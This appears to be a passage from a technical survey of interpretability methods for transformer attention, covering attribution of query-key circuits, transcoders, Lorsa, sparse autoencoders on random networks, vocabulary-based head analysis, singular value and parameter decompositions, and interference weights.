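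A model's answer sometimes depends on which heads carry information between positions. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both cases, the position of the colour word received information from similar features at "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attended strongly when the colour and fruit matched, and the other when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". An explanation that lists only the features at each position would leave out this mechanism.

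### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues found a head that, in a poem, attends from the second half of the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It looks like an induction head, although "gleam" had not appeared earlier in the poem. The largest term in the QK attribution paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In ordinary induction, the pair would match the current token with a position that follows an earlier copy of it.

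The OV attribution was the same as in literal copying. A feature for a line break at the attended position contributed to a feature for predicting a line break. The head therefore uses the rhyme only to find where to attend, then copies what is there. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, match opposites, and match corresponding positions in two lists.

They had less success with the head that attends to places that don't belong. Besides attending to foreign cities, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi didn't. QK attribution helped explain why it attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a". The largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature at the "a". An earlier head had written the Zambia feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity.

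But the rule didn't fit many of the ordinary texts on which this head was active. Some of those texts had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. The head had singled out the foreign city in 98% of the 185 test sentences, but those sentences were designed to isolate the mechanism, so the figure doesn't show that the mechanism explains most of what the head does.

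QK attribution also depends on the features one starts with. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for interpretable low-rank parts of the query-key space itself, and reports finding some for semantic categories.

### Replacing the attention layer

The attributions still treat the original heads as the units. Another approach is to train a replacement for a whole attention layer out of many simpler units. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, presented multi-token transcoders, which they describe as preliminary work. Each feature has an encoder, a decoder and a list of numbers $c_{kh}$ that specify how much it uses the attention pattern of each original head. The predicted output at position $i$ is, apart from a constant,

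$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k f_k \sum_j \Big(\sum_h c_{kh}\, a^{(h)}_{ij}\Big) s_k(x_j).$$

The encoder detects feature $k$ at each earlier position $j$, a mixture of the original attention patterns moves it to position $i$, and the decoder writes it in the direction $f_k$. One feature tracked sentiment in passages where a negative sentiment is negated. It wrote with a positive value up to the reversal and a negative value after it.

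Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) also learns new attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced each 12-head attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, and each 32-head layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000. Each unit reads a single number from every position it attends to, takes a weighted sum of these numbers, and writes the result along a single direction. Training makes the units' combined output match that of the original layer.

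At each position, Lorsa uses only the units with the largest values, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Because the output directions have length 1, a unit's value equals its activation norm, apart from the sign.

| Method | Source of the attention pattern | What the method describes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | the original heads, before the SAE is applied | what the layer writes |
| Multi-token transcoder | a fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns for each feature | what moves, and between which positions |
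| Lorsa | newly learned queries and keys, shared by groups of units | what moves, where, and what determines the attention |

Units with one output direction can be easy to understand. For example, the Llama version of Lorsa uses three units to identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

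He and colleagues also used an automated test to compare the Pythia units with SAE features. In this test, a language model writes a description of a unit, and the description is scored by how well it predicts the unit's activity. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

Lorsa's queries and keys remain complicated. Accuracy fell when He and colleagues reduced their dimensions, so they kept the original 64 dimensions in Pythia and 128 in Llama, and had groups of 64 or 128 units share the same queries and keys. A group that shares an attention pattern closely resembles an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at any time. Lorsa may therefore have simplified the outputs of heads more than the computation of their attention patterns.

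### How copying becomes hundreds of features

In all three methods, each feature or unit can write only along one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this splits behaviours such as copying into many features. A head that copies whatever name it attends to, for example, has to write different vectors for "John" and "Mary". A single unit can't write both because it can only scale one vector, so copying vectors that span 50 dimensions takes at least 50 units.

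The learned dictionaries contain many such fragments. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict a particular token, such as "board", by induction. Lorsa has one unit for continuing repeated sequences with "you" and others for last names or abbreviations.

An importance score for a head can combine several jobs, while a score for a rank-one unit may cover only a small part of one job. For example, if copying reduces the average loss by 0.05 and a dictionary divides this reduction equally among 500 units, each unit accounts for only 0.0001. All 500 could then rank near the bottom even though copying as a whole is important.

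Jermyn and colleagues looked for natural groups by clustering features that use similar mixtures of heads. They had expected many small groups for simple associations and a few large ones for copying. Instead, the group sizes varied continuously, so there was no obvious point at which to stop splitting or merging features.

### Do several heads share one feature?

The replacements also provide evidence about attention superposition. When Jermyn et al. restricted each feature to a single head, their transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. He et al. found that about 25% of the Lorsa units were spread across several original heads.

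Both results suggest that one head is often too small a unit, but neither is the confirmed example that Luger and colleagues were still looking for in 2026. If three name movers each copy "John", a transcoder restricted to single heads needs three features where an ordinary one needs one, yet each name mover is easy to understand by itself. Similarly, the Lorsa unit for "you" draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5 of Pythia, and both are recognisable induction heads.

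Features can also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 in an 18-layer model, first separately and then together. The joint SAE reached the same error with about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs. Any method applied to one layer at a time will count such shared features twice.

### Rules that predict when a feature is active

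Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which can be subjective. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to derive explicit rules from the weights instead. They trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and wrote the activity of each output feature as a sum over input features, using the substitution described above.

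The simplest result is a skip-gram rule, which predicts that a feature is active when one input feature follows another at any distance. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. The dictionary for the residual stream has 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues used the weights to select 10,000 candidate pairs for each output feature. They then ranked these pairs by the product of two weight-based scores (how strongly the pair attracts attention and how strongly the attended feature promotes the output) and, separately, by gradients computed on a small set of texts.

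This comparison repeats the earlier one between magnitude and gradients, but with pairs of features instead of heads. The gradient ranking used fewer rules and found more of the cases in which a feature was active, but it also gave more false alarms. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features fairly well, though less well in later layers. The test was rather easy because it compared each feature's strongest activations with randomly chosen texts on which the feature was inactive, so it contained few near misses.

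Some features depend on something being absent. One is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but much less so if "twitter" also appears. The weights explain why:

| Earlier token | Attention score from "com" | Effect on the feature when attended to |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

By itself, "twitter" hardly affects the feature, since −0.007 is close to zero. Its influence comes from drawing attention away from "://". Measuring the size of each token's contribution would therefore miss this influence. Friedman and colleagues found a potential distractor of this kind for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer. When they inserted such distractors into texts, the features became less active, and adding more copies reduced their activity further.

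Other features depend on counting. One is more active the more times "games" has appeared, and a rule about a single pair of tokens can't express that. Someone who reads only the texts with the strongest activations can easily miss both kinds of rule, because those texts rarely show what would have switched the feature off.

### What the reconstructions leave out

All these methods leave part of the computation unexplained, and the length of the error vector doesn't measure how much that part matters. A short error vector can change the prediction, depending on its direction, just as a layer with a small relative update can. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore distinguishes reconstruction, which measures how closely a transcoder matches the MLP's output, from replacement, which measures how well the whole model predicts when transcoders replace its MLPs.

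Researchers who trace predictions through a graph of features usually add the reconstruction errors as separate nodes, which keep the sums correct but have no interpretation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a replacement score for such graphs, the share of influence on the answer that passes only through interpretable nodes. It compared four kinds of transcoder that each write to several later layers. The one with the largest reconstruction error had the second-highest replacement score, because it used 452 active features per token, which gave it many more paths. A high replacement score can come from more features to examine rather than from a more accurate or simpler explanation.

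Kamath and colleagues tried combining transcoders for the MLPs with SAEs or multi-token transcoders for attention, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. They used SAEs on the residual stream instead, which made their description of the MLPs less general. Even then, they couldn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, because error nodes hid part of the information from the question.

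Using a different kind of dictionary may not fill these gaps. He et al. found that Lorsa and attention-output SAEs tend to make large errors on the same tokens and in similar directions.

Most units in both methods are also inactive, whereas SAEs of the same size for MLP outputs or the residual stream can have only a few inactive units. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests this is because attention outputs vary mainly along fewer dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations of this kind had more dead features. The size of a dictionary is therefore a poor estimate of how many features an attention layer uses.

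### Features in a model that has learned nothing

A more basic objection is that an SAE might produce convincing features even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the original models and of versions with random weights. For some of these versions, they drew each matrix's weights from a distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

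They then had a language model describe a sample of 100 features from each SAE. To score the descriptions, they showed it texts with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks matched the feature's activity. In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores and did similarly on several measures of reconstruction quality. The similarity was greatest in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that even repeated words had unrelated vectors. Scores then fell to about chance in the largest model.

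The random models did differ from trained ones in what their features represented. Heap and colleagues measured whether a feature's strongest activations were concentrated on one token or spread over many. Features became less tied to single tokens in the deeper layers of trained models, while most features in random models continued to respond to one or a few tokens. A feature that always responds to the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, but it may only show that the network preserves information from its input.

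In the January 2026 version of their paper, Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't show that an SAE has found learned computation. They don't conclude that SAEs are useless or that their features in trained models are artefacts. They suggest that text may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve or even amplify, so an SAE could be describing a random network correctly. They recommend comparing SAEs with random baselines and measuring how abstract the features are.

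The experiment also shows that weight norms indicate little about what a model has learned. Redrawing a matrix's entries at random with the same mean and variance leaves its norm almost unchanged. Weight norms would therefore rank the layers in nearly the same order in the trained and random models, even though the random model predicts text very badly.

Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, so their result doesn't directly measure the quality of SAEs for attention outputs. But it weakens any argument based only on how interpretable the features look, including the 80% figure for GPT-2 small. It weakens evidence from interventions less. For example, Kissane and colleagues changed a trained model's predictions by replacing "and" with "alongside", without using SAE features.

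## Can the features a component uses be read from its weights?

Sparse autoencoders learn their features from activations, which contain structure from the data that the model may never use. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but its computation doesn't use the relationship between them. A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations may still learn features for segments of the curve.

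A dictionary can also divide the activations differently from the model. Suppose the inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary that divided them the same way would have two active features for every object, one for colour and one for shape. An SAE can learn a feature for each of the four combinations instead, and its sparsity penalty favours this because only one feature is then active per object.

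A similar problem arises when several neurons compute one quantity together. If ten neurons jointly approximate $x^2$, the next matrix may read only one direction in their ten-dimensional activation space. The activations also vary in other directions, and they don't show which direction the next matrix reads. The matrix itself contains this information, which is a reason to analyse weights, or at least to use methods such as transcoders that account for more of the computation.

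However, weights alone might show exactly how a classifier separates class A from class B without showing what A and B are. The same weights could also be safe on one set of inputs and unsafe on another. The weights retain some information about the training data, but mainly what helped with the task. A method that starts from weights therefore needs the model's vocabulary or example inputs to determine what the features mean.

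### Reading a head through the vocabulary

The vocabulary is available without running the model. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended a technique that Elhage and colleagues had used on very small models. Let $E$ be the table of token vectors, with one row per token, and $U$ the unembedding matrix, with one column per token. For a head's OV circuit, the product

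$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U$$

has one entry for every pair of tokens. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head raises the logit of "Paris" when it attends to "France". The estimate leaves out biases, normalisation and any processing by other layers. A similar product for the QK circuit estimates how strongly one token attends to another.

Dar and colleagues also used the vocabulary to transfer weights from a model trained to classify film reviews to a model without that training. In 30% of cases, the second model then classified reviews with 70% accuracy without further training, compared with 50% for guessing. The vocabulary seems to provide a rough set of coordinates that the models share.

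GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so $M$ has 2.5 billion entries for each head. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, reduce them to a score for a chosen relation, such as from a country to its capital. Their method, MAPS, takes a list $D_R$ of token pairs $(s, t)$ that express the relation $R$ and computes

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries in row } s\,\big].$$

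If the list has 100 countries and the capital is among the top $k$ tokens for 60 of them, the head scores 0.6. Elhelo and Geva mostly used $k = 10$, or 25 for Llama's larger vocabulary, and counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 0.15.

The MAPS score depends only on the order of the entries within each row, so multiplying the whole OV product by 10 or dividing it by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged. MAPS therefore measures what a head would write but not how much, and only an experiment can show whether the model relies on the head.

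Elhelo and Geva ran such an experiment for 13 relations. For each relation, they removed the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 in most models, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. The table shows some of the results for Pythia-12B.

| Task | Intact | Highest-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
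| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Copying any token | 100% | 68% | 100% |

The damage was fairly specific. Removing the heads for capitals left accuracy on other tasks at about 90%, but removing the heads for comparative adjectives lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%. In the Llama-3.1 models, the losses were often smaller, but they exceeded those in both comparisons for 9 of 11 relations. Weights alone can therefore identify heads needed for a particular task, which a ranking by total weight norm isn't designed to do.

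The scores also support the claim that a single head can do several jobs. Of the heads that implemented any relation, 11% to 38%, depending on the model, implemented relations from more than one category, such as translation and factual knowledge. In GPT-2 small, MAPS found 25 heads, unreported in earlier circuit studies, that copy names or perform similar operations.

To find what a head does without a prepared list of relations, Elhelo and Geva rank tokens by how much the OV circuit lengthens their vectors, $\|e_t W_V W_O\| / \|e_t\|$. Dividing by the length of the token's own vector keeps tokens with long vectors from dominating the list. They then ask GPT-4o to look for a pattern in what the head maps the top 30 tokens to. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in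 the early and last layers.

Early heads may use features that don't correspond to output tokens. MAPS doesn't examine the QK circuit, and it can't describe features for idioms or positions because it needs pairs of single tokens. A head's behaviour can also change with context. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for mapping a country to its capital correlated at 0.85 with what heads wrote on real prompts. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt.

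### What a singular value measures

MAPS describes a head in terms of tokens, which researchers choose in advance. Singular value decomposition (SVD) takes the directions from the matrix itself. It writes the output of an OV product $W = W_V W_O$ as

$$xW = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x \cdot u_k)\,v_k,$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that the head reads along, and the $v_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that it writes along. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how strongly the head maps $u_k$ to $v_k$, as *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) explains in its analysis of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm. SVD therefore divides a head's weight norm among at most 64 directions in GPT-2 small.

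In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black projected singular vectors onto the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting lists of tokens. Elhelo and Geva object that this technique ignores which inputs lead to which outputs. Researchers still use it to study individual heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025), for example, applies it to heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that help produce factual answers.

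The model doesn't necessarily use a direction with a large singular value, just as a head with a large OV norm doesn't necessarily produce a long output. The contribution of direction $k$ has length $\sigma_k\,|x \cdot u_k|$, which is small if the inputs have small enough projections onto $u_k$. Even a long contribution has no effect if later components don't read along $v_k$.

Singular values are also hard to compare across layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the norms of QK products in GPT-2 small tend to fall with depth, while those of OV products tend to rise. A single ranking across layers would therefore favour early layers for the QK circuit and late layers for the OV circuit.

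The singular vectors are also partly arbitrary when singular values are equal. The identity matrix is an extreme case, since any set of perpendicular directions gives a valid decomposition of it.

### Do singular vectors point along features?

Still, there is reason to expect singular vectors to match features sometimes. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small model to store 20 features in ten dimensions, together with one attention head. They trained the head to attend when one feature was present at the current position and another at the position it could attend to. The trained QK product had a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features.

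In a larger version, the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features, some more strongly than others. Each pair got its own singular vectors, with larger singular values for the pairs that needed a stronger response. The size of a singular value therefore measured importance in this model, but all the features had similar strengths, so large singular values never had to compensate for weak inputs.

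Franco and colleagues also prove that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly over all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors point somewhat away from the features. When they made the features about as unevenly spread as those in GPT-2's most uneven layers, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. If singular vectors match features, only a few of them should explain why a head attends to a given token. For each head, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the attended token's score, and divided this difference among the singular directions. For heads in Pythia-160M's circuit for completing "John", one to four directions were typically enough to account for the whole difference.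 Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values made the result much less sparse, so the sparsity depends on the directions and not only on the singular values.

The count may be too low because some contributions are negative. If four directions contribute 5, 4, −3 and −3, the difference is 3. The first direction alone exceeds this total, so the count is one, although the other three also matter.

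The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. This is direct evidence against judging a direction's importance by its singular value, at least in the QK circuit. Directions with large singular values may add similar amounts to every token's score, and the softmax cancels whatever is added equally to all of them. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), by contrast, requires the singular values in both circuits to be large enough before a head can pass information between tokens. The two findings are compatible only if that threshold is low.

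Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead chose directions by their effect on the model's predictions. They multiplied every singular value in the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small by a mask between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to keep the predictions unchanged on one task while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. For OV and MLP matrices, they replaced the suppressed part of the input with activations from an altered prompt, much as in resample ablation.

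| Task | Directions removed | Predictions that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Completing "John" | 91.3% | 77% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 86% |
| Predicting a later year | 95.2% | 33% |

Ahmad and colleagues report that the directions their masks selected preserved predictions much better than the directions with the largest singular values or a random choice. This shows that singular value size isn't the best criterion, but the comparison favours the masks because the researchers trained them to preserve predictions. The last row shows that a small set of directions did not reproduce every task well.

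In one name-mover head, ranking the singular directions by size places those most relevant to a task about names below the top. The largest direction responds mainly to the first token of the text. The seventh largest separates names such as "Mary" from actions such as "gave", and the 28th responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention.

### Removal as the criterion

SVD splits a weight matrix into perpendicular parts, with no more parts than the matrix's rank. Features in superposition outnumber the rank and overlap. Parameter decomposition has neither restriction and writes the matrix as a sum of many rank-one parts. Part $c$ reads the input $x$ along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, so it contributes $(x \cdot v_c)\,u_c$ to the output.

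A matrix has countless decompositions of this kind, so researchers need a criterion for choosing one. The attribution-based version, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses gradients to estimate which parts are necessary for a given input. Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced later that year, learns a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every part on every input and tests it by removing parts at random. Their 2026 adversarial version, VPD, also searches for the most harmful removals.

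Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe the procedure. VPD multiplies each part by a mask $m_c$:

$$y(m) = \sum_c m_c\,(x \cdot v_c)\,u_c + m_\Delta\, x\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

Here $\Delta$ is what the parts leave out of the original matrix, and its mask $m_\Delta$ can take any value from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 has to stay, while a part with importance 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. Training penalises any change in the model's final predictions under these masks. It also penalises a large $\Delta$ and high importance, the latter so that each input needs few parts.

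A component's size doesn't determine its importance here. Its importance can be 0 if later layers don't use the vector it writes, however long that vector is, but must be high if the answer depends on the vector, even a short one.

Removing many parts at once also avoids some problems with removing heads one at a time. If either of two parts can supply "John", at least one needs a high importance, because otherwise the masks may remove both. If two parts cancel each other out, removing both does no harm, but an adversarial search can find the mask that removes only one. Each part therefore needs an importance above 0 if the other's uncancelled output would change the prediction.

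These guarantees hold only to the extent that training succeeds. Cao and colleagues report that researchers had demonstrated VPD only on a four-layer model. VPD may be difficult to apply to larger models because the training signal for an early matrix has to pass through all the layers after it.

### A shared code for activations and weights

Cao and colleagues propose Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which combines weights with features from activations. Each part has a read direction $v_c$, a write direction $u_c$ and a gate $g_c$ that is either 0 or 1. The reconstructed output is

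$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(x \cdot v_c)\,u_c.$$

Suppose a part reads along $(1, 0)$ and writes along $(0, 2)$. For the input $(3, 1)$, it contributes $(0, 6)$ if its gate is open and nothing if its gate is closed.

Ideally, each part would affect or depend on only a few features. Testing that directly requires an intervention for every pair of part and feature, which means about 604 million pairs for the 24,576 parts and equally many features that the researchers used in GPT-2 small. ASPD instead ties each part to one feature through a shared sparse code. An encoder reads the residual stream $r$ and produces a list of numbers $s_c$, of which an average of 32 are active at each token. If $s_c$ is positive, feature $c$ is present and gate $c$ opens. Training minimises

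$$\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|r - \hat{r}\|^2,$$

where $y$ is the true output of the weight matrix and $\hat{r}$ is the reconstruction of the stream from the code. The second term makes the code describe what the stream contains, as in an SAE. The first makes the same code choose which parts of the matrix act.

Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of this scheme, in which the same vector opens the gate and reads the input. ASPD separates the two roles, so a part's gate can respond to one property of the residual stream while the part itself reads a different direction.

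ASPD lacks two of VPD's requirements. Its parts don't have to add up to the original matrix, and training no longer tests whether the final predictions stay the same when parts are ablated. Cao and colleagues dropped these requirements partly because they made transcoders worse. Adding the ablation test lowered one interpretability score in GPT-2 small from 0.54 to 0.18.

Without them, size comes back in through the squared error, which gives little weight to short vectors, as it does in an SAE.

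### Tests on three models

Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix in each of three models, and trained VPD and a transcoder on the same matrices for comparison. In the intruder test, a language model was given four texts on which one part was active and one text on which a different part was active, and had to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would score 0.20.

For the editing test, they trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and chose one of its features as a target. They then identified the parts that seemed to affect the target most, subtracted them from the weights, and measured how much of the total change in SAE features was in the target. The table gives the results for ASPD, the transcoder and VPD, in that order.

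| Matrix | Intruder score | Share of the change on the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input, layer 0 | 0.68 / 0.54 / 0.37 | 4.0% / 4.9% / 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output, layer 13 | 0.62 / 0.29 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 1.2% / 0.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output, layer 17 | 0.57 / 0.60 / 0.22 | 5.3% / 5.0% / 2.0% |

On Gemma, VPD did no better than guessing, and its parts were redundant. The sets of tokens that activated two parts overlapped by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. In another test, a language model compared the texts that activated a part with those that activated the SAE feature that the part affected most. For ASPD, these texts matched better than those for random pairs in all three models.

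ASPD's advantage over the transcoder is less consistent. ASPD did much better on the MLP matrix in Gemma, but the two methods did about equally well on Qwen's attention matrix, the only one of the three that belongs to attention heads.

The edits were only moderately precise. On Qwen, when the researchers removed the chosen ASPD parts, only about 5% of the resulting change fell on the target feature. That was 6.7 times the share from removing random parts. The transcoder's share was almost the same, at 5.0%, but it was only 2.5 times the share from random removal. The two ratios therefore differ mostly because removing random parts put a larger share of the change on the target for the transcoder than for ASPD.

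The comparison with VPD also has limits. Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, on models much larger than the one its developers had used, though they tried settings that should favour it. Counting a VPD part as active only when its importance exceeded 0.1 raised its intruder score on GPT-2 small from 0.37 to 0.53, but on Gemma only from 0.20 to 0.22. They did not test whether the model's predictions survive any combination of permitted removals, which is what VPD is trained for, or how well a model predicts when ASPD's active parts replace its original matrix. The result would be more convincing if another team replicated it, ideally with VPD's developers tuning their own method.

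### Parts of heads in the "John" circuit

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small at once, into 442,368 parts. They examined the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier work had established which heads matter, so they asked what each head reads and writes.

| Role of the head | What its parts respond to or write |
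|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | reads "John" and writes that the current token follows a name |
| Induction | matches a name with a token that follows a name |
| Detects repetition | matches "John" with the earlier "John" and writes that a name is repeated |
| Inhibits the repeated name | reads names, more strongly when repeated, and writes a signal against certain names |
| Name mover | reads a female name, promotes female names and suppresses male ones |

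The parts also show how the heads connect. Output parts of the induction and repetition heads were among the strongest inputs to the inhibiting head, and the inhibiting head's output parts fed into the name mover's queries.

Some of these links have causal support. Subtracting one query part and one key part from the inhibiting head's weights greatly reduced its attention from the final "to" to the repeated "John". A similar edit removed the induction head's attention pattern. The induction part also responded much more strongly to a sequence of random tokens the second time it appeared. The evidence for many other links is weaker because it rests on gradients and on how well write and read directions line up.

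The explanation is also coarser than the computation it describes. Cao and colleagues found no part specific to "Mary" in the name mover. A preference for female names can separate "Mary" from "John" but not from "Anna". The induction head has a part for tokens after a name, but none for tokens after "John". Some of the strongest contributions to the previous-token head's attention came from parts active on 8.5% and 23% of all tokens, which reveal little about what the head responds to. The explanation covers only one prompt in a small model.

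The shared code describes the whole residual stream, so it contains features that a given matrix may not use, and ASPD still assigns each of them a part. Cao and colleagues assume that the parts for unused features will have small norms. This is plausible when the matrix barely responds to a feature, since a large part would add an error to the reconstructed output. But a matrix can respond strongly to a feature and write a long vector that later layers don't use. The part would then be large even though the model's predictions don't depend on it.

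## Does size measure importance once the weights are written in features?

An entry of a weight matrix usually has no meaning by itself, because it connects coordinates of the residual stream rather than features. If the weights were rewritten as connections between features, a large weight would mean that one feature strongly promotes another, and size might become a better measure of importance.

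Researchers call the strength of such a direct connection a virtual weight. If one component writes a feature along the direction $f$ and a later one reads along the direction $e$, the virtual weight between them is the dot product $f \cdot e$. If a matrix $W$ lies on the path, the virtual weight is $f W e^{\top}$.

### Where interference weights come from

Superposition gives some virtual weights a value that serves no purpose. Take the three features that share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, and suppose that a later layer only has to read each of them back out. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. The actual virtual weights are the dot products of the three directions:

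$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The six entries of −0.5 are by-products of the overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such interference weights in small artificial models. Later work defines an interference weight as a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

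In the example, the useful weights are twice as large as the others, so a researcher could find them by size. Olah and colleagues got a similar result with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained two copies of the model from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

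The researchers then gave a model a harder task, in which the features had to influence each other according to a sparse random matrix. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. The overlap resembled what they had seen in a real one-layer language model, though they describe these results as very preliminary. They add that interference weights take part in the model's computation and may be one reason why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network.

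### A one-layer model written out in full

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The model has four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward neurons with the 4,096 features of a transcoder and left the heads unchanged. The model has no normalisation, so the path between any two units is a fixed product of matrices.

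The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 input units. Six kinds of virtual weight connect them to the features and the output:

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| current token or position → output token | 21.0 million |
| current token or position → feature | 21.0 million |
| feature → output token | 16.8 million |
| attended token or position → output token, through each head | 83.9 million |
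| attended token or position → feature, through each head | 83.9 million |
| pair of tokens or positions → attention score, in each head | 104.9 million |

For tokens, the fourth row contains the same product that Dar and colleagues used to read a head's OV circuit through the vocabulary. The virtual weights total about 331 million, more than a hundred times the 2.9 million original parameters they are computed from, so they can't vary independently. Removing a single virtual weight therefore doesn't correspond to any edit of the original matrices, and Turner and colleagues remove weights in the expanded model instead. They also add the transcoder's error back to the output so that the expanded model makes the same predictions as the original.

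### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues compare the size of each virtual weight with two other measures. Effectiveness measures how far the weight moves the model's predictions:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right].$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, $p$ contains the model's output probabilities, and $\operatorname{Var}_p$ is the variance of the contributions when tokens are drawn with those probabilities. The formula uses the Fisher information of the softmax to approximate the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predictions with and without the weight. If a weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, which matches its lack of effect on the predictions because the softmax cancels equal additions.

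For a weight that leads to a single output token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source. For a token as source, $s$ is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. Size is thus one of three factors. The second is how often and how strongly the source is active, which also enters Wanda's score. The third is whether the target token is plausible at that point. The expression has the same form as the one in Optimal Brain Damage.

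Suppose a token has a virtual weight of 4 to an output that the model gives a probability of one in a million, and a weight of 1 to an output with a probability of 30%. Where the token is present, the first weight has an effectiveness of $\frac{1}{2} \times 16 \times 10^{-6} = 0.000008$ and the second of $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.105$. The smaller weight is about 13,000 times as effective.

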